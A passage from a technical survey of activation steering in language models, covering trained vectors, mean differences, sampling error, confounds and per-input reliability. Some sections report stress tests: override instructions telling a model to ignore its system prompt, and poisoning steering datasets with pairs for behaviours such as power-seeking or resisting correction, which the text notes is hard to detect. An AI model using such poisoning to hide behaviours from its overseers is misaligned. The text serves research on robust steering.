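The four-token vectors beat the all-token ones with both objectives, and in Qwen one of them scored slightly higher than prompting. For the mean difference, this comparison again uses only AxBench's old scores, and it has none for Qwen. Bao and colleagues did not try a mean difference computed at the same four tokens. They argue that an all-token vector can't simply be applied at those four tokens instead, because the best direction is different in the two cases.

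Steering can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on tasks that overall scores on short, general instructions don't measure. Bao and colleagues tested the steered models on small versions of a knowledge test (MMLU) and a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each cell gives the accuracy on MMLU, then on GSM8K.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54% / 79% | 74% / 93% | 74% / 97% |
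| Prompting | 54% / 61% | 62% / 89% | 64% / 93% |
| Likelihood, all tokens | 42% / 11% | 54% / 9% | 41% / 7% |
| Likelihood, four tokens | 53% / 51% | 55% / 68% | 58% / 78% |

The models lost nearly all of their ability to solve the problems when steered with the all-token vectors. Part of this loss came from strict marking, because a model steered towards programming sometimes wrote a correct program without stating the answer, which was marked wrong. Halving the strength brought accuracy in mathematics back to 75 per cent in the 9B model and 82 per cent in Qwen. Nobody tested the mean difference this way, so it is unclear whether it would harm problem-solving less while producing the same amount of the concept in the output.

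On the mathematics prompts, which are about 1,000 tokens long, the four-token vectors got much less of the concept into the two Gemma models' answers than the all-token vectors did. The amounts were about the same only in Qwen.

### Where trained vectors win, and what they cost

Trained vectors clearly outperform prompting when the user's instructions oppose the steering. Bao and colleagues rewrote the test instructions to tell the model to avoid the concept. The score for prompting fell to between 0.08 and 0.13, while the all-token likelihood vector still scored 0.59 in the 2B model, 0.79 in the 9B model and 0.91 in Qwen.

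The pattern is similar when the aim is to suppress a behaviour. Wu, Yu and colleagues used steering to suppress 20 simple behaviours, such as using emojis or answering in Spanish, while the user told the model to ignore its system prompt. In Gemma 3 12B, the RePS vector scored 0.87 out of 2, compared with 0.43 for a system prompt placed before the user's request and 0.17 for one placed after it. Without such an attack, prompting suppressed AxBench's concepts better than either trained vector did in every model.

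The established advantage of trained steering vectors over the mean difference is in getting a given topic or kind of wording into an answer. Bao and colleagues point out that mean differences already steer broad traits such as sycophancy fairly easily, and the AxBench comparisons don't test such traits.

Training one RePS vector takes 5 to 8 minutes, so 500 concepts need roughly 40 to 70 hours of computing on one device. A likelihood vector for Gemma 2 2B takes about a minute and a half. Tuning adds much more. Wu, Yu and colleagues needed about 1,000 runs to find settings for all their methods and models. Bao and colleagues estimate that training the strength requires up to 768 extra tuning runs per model and layer, but removes the need to search over 14 strengths for each vector. By their estimate, this reduces the total number of runs beyond about 55 vectors, but they count a training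 run as equal to testing one strength. Once a vector exists, using it takes no more computation than using a mean difference.

### Training on a few examples

Trained steering vectors can work with few labelled examples. *COLD-Steer* (2026) says that trained interventions need many, as well as several passes over the data and a lot of tuning. But with only three example responses per concept, Bao and colleagues' four-token vector scored 0.438 in Gemma 2 2B. The mean difference scored 0.297 in AxBench at the same layer with 144 texts, although that average covers 500 concepts and the three-example result only ten. Retuning for the small data set did not help (0.433). With more examples, the answers expressed the concept better and were of higher quality.

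Steering vectors can even be trained on one example. Subramani and colleagues' early vectors each encoded a single sentence, and Bao and colleagues cite 2025 work by Dunefsky and Cohan that controls safety-relevant behaviours with vectors trained on one example. However, it is impossible to tell from one response which of its properties is the concept, so success on new prompts is the only evidence that the vector has captured more than the wording. The fairest comparison with little data is again SteerScope, where RePS with 24 texts per concept still did much better than the mean difference in the 9B model.

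*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) describes a different method, despite the similar name. It searches for text that, when added to a prompt, reproduces the activations a mean-difference vector would cause. For a vector that makes the model answer in German, the text had almost the same effect as the vector. This result supports using the mean difference as a target but doesn't provide an alternative to it.

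### Whether training finds the same vector twice

If moving along some direction changes none of the model's predictions on the training data, the loss has no gradient along it, and plain gradient descent leaves the vector's component in that direction at its starting value. In the film-review example, the verdict depends only on the first coordinate, so training from $(0,0.5)$ and from $(0,-0.5)$ could end at $(1,0.5)$ and $(1,-0.5)$. Both vectors have the same effect on the verdict, but their cosine similarity is 0.6. Someone who took the first vector for the model's representation of sentiment would conclude that favourable reviews are longer, while someone who took the second would conclude that they are shorter.

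Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a general argument. For small pushes, steering changes the output scores (logits) by $\alpha Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the activation. If $Jv_0=0$, then

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv ,$$

so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. The algebra is correct, but it requires a $v_0$ that works for every prompt, and each prompt has its own $J$. The directions that all prompts ignore may be far fewer than those that any one prompt ignores.

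Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments don't show that such directions are common. They estimate how many exist from the variation in activations over 200 prompts, which can span at most 199 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama, regardless of what the later layers respond to. In another test, they take a mean difference $v$ and add a random perpendicular vector of the same length. In Qwen2.5 3B this changed the logits about as much as $v$ itself had, so the model did not ignore the added vector. Replacing $v$ with a random vector moves the activation about $\sqrt2$ times as far as adding one, which alone would make the change from adding 0.71 times as large as the change from replacing. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that adding had the smaller effect, but the factor in Qwen was 0.67 to 0.73, about what the distances predict. Only the lower factors in Llama, 0.47 to 0.68, suggest some insensitivity.

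They also find that mean differences and principal components led to similar ratings for traits such as politeness, even where the two vectors pointed in different directions (for sentiment in Llama, their cosine was −0.54). Similar ratings could also mean that neither vector had much effect. None of these vectors came from gradient descent, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about trained vectors.

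How similar two trained vectors are depends on what changes between the training runs. Bao and colleagues report cosines above 0.5 between vectors trained for likelihood and for preference, but below 0.25 between all-token and four-token vectors for the same concept. Both kinds of cosine were lower in larger models. Wu, Yu and colleagues also found high similarity between likelihood and RePS vectors, as one would expect if a large $\beta$ makes the objectives nearly the same. When they repeated a run with different random seeds, the best scores differed by at most 0.05, but they didn't compare the directions. The starting vector probably matters little in their set-up, since its length is about 1 and the final length is 20 to 30.

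Although the likelihood and RePS vectors were similar, the likelihood vectors were better at detecting concepts and worse at steering. Under excessive steering, likelihood vectors tended to make the model repeat single words, while RePS vectors tended to make it produce fragments of phrases. Calling a trained vector the model's own representation of the concept would also require showing that ordinary text moves activations along it and that removing it impairs the behaviour.

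The three kinds of direction can also differ almost completely. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a puzzle in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack after a wrong step. They looked for a direction that represents being on the way to a correct answer, using probes, mean differences and vectors optimised to make a correct final answer more probable. All three methods used the same solution attempts and the same places in the model, and every vector had length 1.

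By the end of an attempt, probes predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. The mean differences varied least from one point in the solution to another, and the optimised vectors varied much more. In the residual stream, the optimised vectors were hardly more similar to the other two directions than random vectors would be. None of the three methods consistently improved the model's reasoning, possibly because the puzzle requires a different next step for each set of numbers, while a fixed vector adds the same push every time.

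## How much data the mean difference needs, and what corrupts it

A mean difference computed from a sample of texts has sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Adding more texts of the same kind doesn't remove other errors. For example, if the positive and negative texts differ in topic as well as in the concept, the mean difference will include the topic difference however large the sample is.

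### Sampling error

Take $n$ contrast pairs with differences $D_i$, drawn independently from a distribution with mean $\delta$, and let $\hat\delta$ be their average. In the expected squared error, the cross terms between different pairs vanish, which leaves

$$\mathbb E\|\hat\delta-\delta\|^2=\frac1n\,\mathbb E\|D-\delta\|^2=\frac1n\big(\mathbb E\|D\|^2-\|\delta\|^2\big).$$

The typical error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. Pairs whose texts share their content have a smaller $\mathbb E\|D-\delta\|^2$. In the film-review example where length raises both coordinates, this quantity was 9 for random pairs and 1 for pairs of equal length, so it takes nine times as many random pairs to reach the same accuracy.

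With thousands of dimensions, most of the error is usually perpendicular to $\delta$. The cosine between the estimate and the true mean difference is then roughly

$$\cos(\hat\delta,\delta)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(\rho^2-1)/n}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb E\|D\|^2}}{\|\delta\|} .$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the typical length of a single pair difference divided by the length of the mean difference. It is 1 if every pair differs by the same vector, and it grows when the differences point in various directions and partly cancel.

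| Pairs | Cosine for $\rho=2$ | Cosine for $\rho=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun used 36 data sets of two-answer questions about an assistant's behaviour and views, with activations from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. For each data set, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. On most data sets, the average cosine similarity to the reference vector exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

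The formula gives similar values. In Braun's data, $\rho$ was about 2 for the behaviours easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest. With $\rho=4$ and 150 pairs, the expected cosine with the reference vector is 0.97, slightly higher than the 0.95 in the table because each subset is part of the reference data.

On most of these data sets, 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector, but the number needed depends on $\rho$. When Braun added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and read the activation just before the answer, ten pairs gave a cosine above 0.95 on most data sets, probably because the two prompts in every pair differ by the same change of instruction. These more stable vectors did not steer consistently better than the others.

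A small sample also makes the vector too long, since

$$\mathbb E\|\hat\delta\|^2=\|\delta\|^2+\frac1n\,\mathbb E\|D-\delta\|^2 .$$

With $\rho=4$ and 15 pairs, half of the expected squared length is noise. Such noise may explain why, in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), adding contrast examples made the raw mean difference shorter but improved steering. Vectors from many examples kept improving at higher strengths, while those from few examples worked best at low strengths, perhaps because scaling up a noisy vector also scales up its noise.

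### What more data does not remove

Im and Li consider an ideal case in which every pair differs by the same vector $v^*$. The mean difference then equals $v^*$, even with one pair. The first principal component of the pair differences is undefined because they don't vary, and a classifier's weights may only approximate the direction of $v^*$. But $v^*$ contains everything that changes within a pair. If each positive text is also more formal than its partner, the mean difference captures formality as well as the concept.

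A feature can distort the vector even if most of the positive texts lack it. Suppose favourable sentiment raises the first coordinate of a review's activation by 2, and mentioning an award adds 5 to the second. If 20 per cent of the positive reviews mention an award and none of the negative ones do, the mean difference is

$$\delta=0.8\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}+0.2\begin{pmatrix}2\\5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

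which is 27 degrees from the sentiment direction. Steering with this vector gives every review a fifth of an award mention. A million reviews chosen in the same way would give the same vector.

Pairing removes the award's contribution to the mean difference if each positive review that mentions an award is paired with a negative review that also mentions one. Every pair then differs by $(2,0)$, and so does the average. If the negative partners mention no award, pairing doesn't change the mean difference, because a fifth of the pairs still differ by $(2,5)$.

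If a feature $u$ occurs in a share $p_+$ of the positive texts and $p_-$ of the negative ones, it contributes $(p_+-p_-)\,u$ to the mean difference. Equal shares remove it on average, but matched pairs work better in a small sample. For example, if 50 positive and 50 negative reviews each have an independent 20 per cent chance of mentioning an award, the coefficient of the award feature in the mean difference has a standard deviation of 0.08. If the reviews are instead paired so that both or neither mention an award, the coefficient is exactly zero.

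*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses this kind of matching on TruthfulQA. For each question, it subtracts the average activation over the wrong answers from the activation for the best answer. It then averages these differences over the questions, so every question has equal weight. Pooling all the answers instead would give questions with many wrong answers more weight in the negative average than in the positive one, and their topics would enter the vector.

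An uneven mix of topics in the training data can badly corrupt the direction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) grouped the instructions for ten AxBench concepts into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. One had the natural mix of topics, and about 90 per cent of the other came from a single topic. Grand-mean centring, a close relative of the mean difference, scored 0.565 on AxBench with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed set. The vector from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, so most of its steering effect went towards changing the topic.

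Subtracting the component along the known topic direction brought the score back to 0.583. The paper's own method, which doesn't need topic labels, projects the vector onto directions estimated from the concept labels and scored 0.543 on the skewed data. Zhao and colleagues' filtering with SAE features is another way to clean a vector after computing it. The experiment covers only ten concepts, and any such projection also removes the part of the concept that lies along the discarded directions.

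In multiple-choice data, the answer letters are a confound. If the answer showing the behaviour were always A, the mean difference would include the difference between the letters A and B. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses data sets in which this answer is A as often as B. The letters then cancel in the average, but each pair still differs by the concept plus or minus a letter vector. A letter vector perpendicular to $\delta$ and 1.7 times as long would by itself make $\rho$ about 2. This may be one reason vectors read at the answer letter need more pairs than vectors read before it.

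### Mislabelled and corrupted pairs

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, deliberately corrupted the training data used to steer Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They tested six behaviours, including power-seeking and wealth-seeking, with 800 training pairs for each. They replaced up to 40 per cent of the pairs with random strings, swapped the labels within pairs, or inserted pairs for a different behaviour. The expected effect of corrupting a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs follows from a short calculation, in which $\delta'$ is the mean difference for the inserted behaviour.

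| Corruption | Expected mean difference | With 20% bad pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random text in both classes | $(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta$ | $0.8\,\delta$ |
| Swapped labels | $(1-2\varepsilon)\,\delta$ | $0.6\,\delta$ |
| Pairs for another behaviour | $(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta+\varepsilon\,\delta'$ | $0.8\,\delta+0.2\,\delta'$ |

Apart from sampling error, the first two kinds of corruption shorten the vector without turning it, and the measurements are consistent with this. Random text barely changed the cosine with the clean vector or the success of steering. Swapped labels also left the cosine almost unchanged, but they shortened the vector much more than random text did, and steering became clearly worse once more than 20 per cent of the pairs were swapped.

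Much of that damage arises because Anderson and colleagues tuned the steering strength on the clean vector and kept it for the corrupted ones. They note that retuning the strength for the corrupted vectors could undo almost all the effect of swapped labels. Retuning would not correct the larger sampling error, however. With 20 per cent of labels swapped, the signal shrinks to 60 per cent of its original size while the individual differences stay just as long, so the same accuracy requires about three times as many pairs.

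Mixing in pairs for another behaviour changes the vector's direction, which adjusting the steering strength cannot correct. The mean differences for coordinating with other AIs and for resisting correction had a cosine similarity of −0.67. If the two vectors are equally long, replacing 30 per cent of the first behaviour's pairs with pairs for the second rotates the vector by 24 degrees and halves its component along the intended direction. In Llama, such mixtures made steering less effective for the intended behaviour and moved the model towards the other behaviour. In Mistral and OLMo, some mixtures weakened the intended effect without increasing the other behaviour.

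When the two behaviours had similar directions, the changes were smaller, and the inserted pairs sometimes improved steering towards the intended behaviour. That makes tampering harder to notice, since someone who tests only the intended behaviour would see nothing wrong. Anderson and colleagues found steering mostly robust when no more than 10 to 20 per cent of the data was bad. A training set ten times as large gave the same pattern with less variation between runs. The corrupted vectors hardly changed scores on a small general-knowledge test.

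They also replaced the ordinary average with robust averages, which limit the influence of outliers. The most successful, by Lee and Valiant, computes the ordinary average, gives less weight to activations far from it, and averages again. When up to 30 per cent of the data was random text, the resulting direction steered as well as one computed from clean data. The method also recovered most of the effect lost to swapped labels, except when 40 per cent were swapped, and it reduced the influence of an opposed behaviour.

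One robust average that Anderson and colleagues tested could make the vector worse when the contaminating data came from a similar behaviour. When they mixed power-seeking pairs into the wealth-seeking data, it gave less weight to genuine wealth-seeking examples and moved closer to power-seeking. The other robust averages they tried, including one based on medians, mostly gave nearly the same vector as the ordinary average. They suggest that these methods failed because the activations are not Gaussian and have more dimensions than there are examples. Taking a robust average of the pair differences, instead of one for each class, did not help consistently.

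None of these experiments tested probes or trained steering vectors, so only theory can suggest whether the mean difference tolerates bad data better than they do. If the classes are balanced, swapping a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels in each class shrinks the mean difference $\delta$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)\,\delta$. The activations themselves don't change, so their total covariance $\Sigma_h$ stays the same. The discriminant becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_h^{-1}\delta$, so it shrinks but keeps its direction. With unlimited data, the discriminant is as robust to random label errors as the mean difference.

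A logistic probe with a weak penalty and fewer examples than dimensions is probably more sensitive to wrong labels than the mean difference is. It can usually fit every label, including the wrong ones, and the texts nearest the boundary determine its direction. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped labels when comparing classifiers, but they compared logistic regression only with SAE probes, not with the mean difference. If a steering vector's training targets include a mislabelled response, gradient descent trains the vector to make that response more probable. How much harm this does at a given error rate is an open question.

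### Steering effects on single inputs

A vector from clean, plentiful data can still fail on many inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, an earlier report on the same research as the thesis, measured the effect of steering separately for each question. Their measure is the change in

$$m=\text{logit}(y^+)-\text{logit}(y^-),$$

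where $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y^-$ the other one. They computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions.

Steering raised $m$ on average but lowered it for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across the 36 data sets. For the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, it was between 9.5 and 22.5 per cent, depending on how the training prompts were written. For the six hardest, it was about half, and with some prompts steering also lowered $m$ on average.

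For a small push along $\delta$, $m$ changes on question $i$ by about $\alpha\,r_i\cdot\delta$, where $r_i$ is the readout for that question. If all questions had the same readout, $m$ would change by the same amount on each. Reversals mean that the readouts differ, or that the push is too large for a linear approximation. In either case, the best single direction for the average question may be wrong for a particular one.

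Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, with or without instructions, worked examples and a final answer, and none solved the problem. Cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors worked about equally well on average and tended to succeed on the same data sets. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less, and were negatively correlated for some prompt types.

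### Predicting where steering will work

A behaviour is easier to steer when its pair differences have a high average cosine with the mean difference. When the pair differences all have the same length, this average is exactly $1/\rho$. So the behaviours that need the most pairs for a stable vector also tend to be those that even a stable vector steers badly.

Steering also had larger effects and fewer reversals when the two classes were better separated along the mean difference. Braun and colleagues measure this separation by the *discriminability index* $d'$, which is the ratio $J(w)$ from the derivation of the discriminant, computed with $w=\delta$ and the average of the two classes' variances. For Gaussian classes of equal spread, a $d'$ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92.

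This is compatible with the evidence that good detection does not imply good steering, because the comparisons are different. Sadeghi and Becker compared several directions for one concept, and the direction that detected it best was not the one that steered best. Braun and colleagues compared one kind of direction across many concepts, and the concepts it detected well were also easier to steer.

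The thesis also computed $d'$ along the discriminant, where it was not significantly correlated with $d'$ along the mean difference. This result is weak evidence about the concepts, because with 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a discriminant can separate almost any two training sets.

Hundia and colleagues used $d'$ to choose which layer to steer. They tested five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Testing five strengths at each of 22 layers takes 110 runs. Testing them only at the layer with the highest $d'$ takes 5 runs, and at the three highest layers takes 15. Computing $d'$ needs no extra runs of the model.

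They did this first for multiple-choice questions, then for free text. For the free-text vectors, the model answered each training prompt twice, once with a system prompt asking for the behaviour and once with one asking for the opposite. The table gives the median share of the best layer's improvement that the chosen layers achieved.

| Activations used for the vector | Highest-$d'$ layer | Best of the top three |
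|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text: average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text: end of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text: last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Choosing layers by $d'$ therefore also works fairly well for free text, unless the vector comes from the last token. There are some failures that the medians don't show. For hallucination in Llama, the vector from the end of the prompt scored 0.44 at the layer with the highest $d'$ and 0.97 at the best layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of token mattered even when each vector was used at its best layer. A vector averaged over the response raised Llama's hallucination score from 0.26 to 0.98, while one from the last token raised it from 0.25 to 0.39.

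Hundia and colleagues also tried to tell from the activations whether steering had worked on a single input. They passed the finished answer back through the unsteered model and checked which side of the midpoint between the classes its activation fell on. In multiple choice, this predicted the outcome well for three of the five behaviours, which had a $d'$ of roughly 5 to 10 (correlations of 0.92 to 1.00). It predicted the outcome poorly for survival instinct and sycophancy, which had a $d'$ between 1.7 and 2.5 (correlations between −0.07 and 0.30).

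The check was unreliable in free text, and its results varied with the behaviour, the model and the token. The test sets had only 32 prompts per behaviour, but the check was clearly less reliable than it was for multiple choice. A multiple-choice answer is one token, and the vector comes from the same position. A long response can begin with the behaviour and then drift away from it, and an average over its tokens may not reflect that change. Even where the check works, it detects a failure only after the model has answered.

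### Several clusters and curved concepts

Low agreement among pair differences can mean that a concept has no single direction. Suppose the concept takes $k$ equally common forms, each with a difference vector of length 1 at right angles to the others. The average of these vectors has length $1/\sqrt k$ and a cosine of $1/\sqrt k$ with each of them. With four forms, the mean difference is 60 degrees from each vector. Adding it moves a text's activation only a quarter of the way along the vector that applies to that text, and equally far along each of the other three.

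In this example $\rho=\sqrt k$, so four forms give 2, the value Braun found for the easiest behaviours, and 16 forms give 4. Random variation between pairs can produce the same values, so one has to check directly whether the pair differences fall into groups. If they do, a separate mean difference for each group fits better, but each is estimated from fewer pairs, and someone has to decide which vector to use for a new text.

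Differences that point in opposite directions are worse, because they cancel. If half the pairs differ by $(0,2)$ and half by $(0,-2)$, the mean difference is zero however many pairs there are. The "larger than" and "smaller than" training sets that Marks and Tegmark pooled came close to this in the 13B model.

A model can also represent a concept along a curve. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model represents the days of the week around a circle. The mean difference between two days is a straight line across that circle. If the two points are opposite each other, the line's midpoint is the centre of the circle, where ordinary text produces no activations. The path around the circle between them is $\pi/2\approx1.57$ times as long as the straight line.

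Raval and colleagues estimate such ratios for behaviours such as power-seeking by training small generative models on the activations. They compare the shortest path along the learned surface with the straight-line distance, and find ratios that differ from 1 and vary between behaviours, which they take as evidence against linear representations. But they measure the straight line in the generative model's compressed coordinates and the path in activation space, so uniform stretching without curvature could also produce a ratio other than 1.

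Their steering method maps activations to features that include squares or cubes of the coordinates, moves them along the mean difference computed there, and maps the result approximately back to an activation. This amounts to following a curved path through the original space. In a test on artificial data, they placed two classes on a sphere and varied its radius. The curved path ended closer to the target class and to the surface than a straight one when the sphere was strongly curved, but had little or no advantage when it was nearly flat.

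Raval and colleagues report that curved steering also beat linear steering on several behaviours in two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5 mini. The gain was larger where their estimate of curvature was higher. Curved steering has more settings than a mean difference, including the polynomial degree and the number of components, and it can only approximately convert the result back to an activation.

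### Responses that cancel in the average

For most language tasks, it is hard to measure exactly how much steering has changed each output. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by steering ShellFlow, a model with about 3 million parameters that generates the particles produced in a collision. The energies and directions of two muons give the mass of the particle that produced them. Many muon pairs come from the Z boson, so the calculated masses form a peak near 91 GeV (a unit of mass in particle physics). The aim was to move this peak without changing the other masses.

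The researchers first computed a mean difference and a probe direction from the activations. Steering with these directions changed the generated masses, but not in a way they could interpret physically. For each muon pair, they then calculated a readout $G_i$, the gradient of the logarithm of the pair's mass with respect to the activations. Adding a vector $v$ to the activations changes this logarithm by about $G_i\cdot v$.

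From gradients scaled to length 1, they built three directions for separating Z pairs from all others: the mean difference, the Fisher direction (the discriminant) and the Fukunaga–Koontz direction, which maximises

$$\frac{v^\top S_Z\,v}{v^\top(S_Z+S_{\text{other}})\,v},$$

where $v^\top S\,v$ is a group's average squared response. If two of the other pairs respond by $+3$ and $-3$, their average response is 0 but their average squared response is 9. The mean difference, which depends only on average responses, can therefore treat a push as harmless when it moves many individual pairs a long way. The Fisher direction penalises spread, but it allows all the other pairs to move together in the same direction.

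The researchers set the strengths so that each direction moved the Z peak about equally far, then measured how much the number of muon pairs changed in each mass interval below 60 GeV. This side effect averaged 72 per cent for the Fisher discriminant, 36 per cent for the mean difference and 11 per cent for Fukunaga–Koontz, a method that counts individual responses.

All three directions come from gradients, so the experiment doesn't compare the usual mean difference of activations with a probe. But it shows that averaging can hide large effects on individual inputs, as it did for Braun's questions. Even the best direction moved some Z pairs further than others, which widened the peak. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues could predict these differences from each pair's own gradient. At a strength of 1, the median error in the predicted mass was only 3 per cent of the pair's shift.
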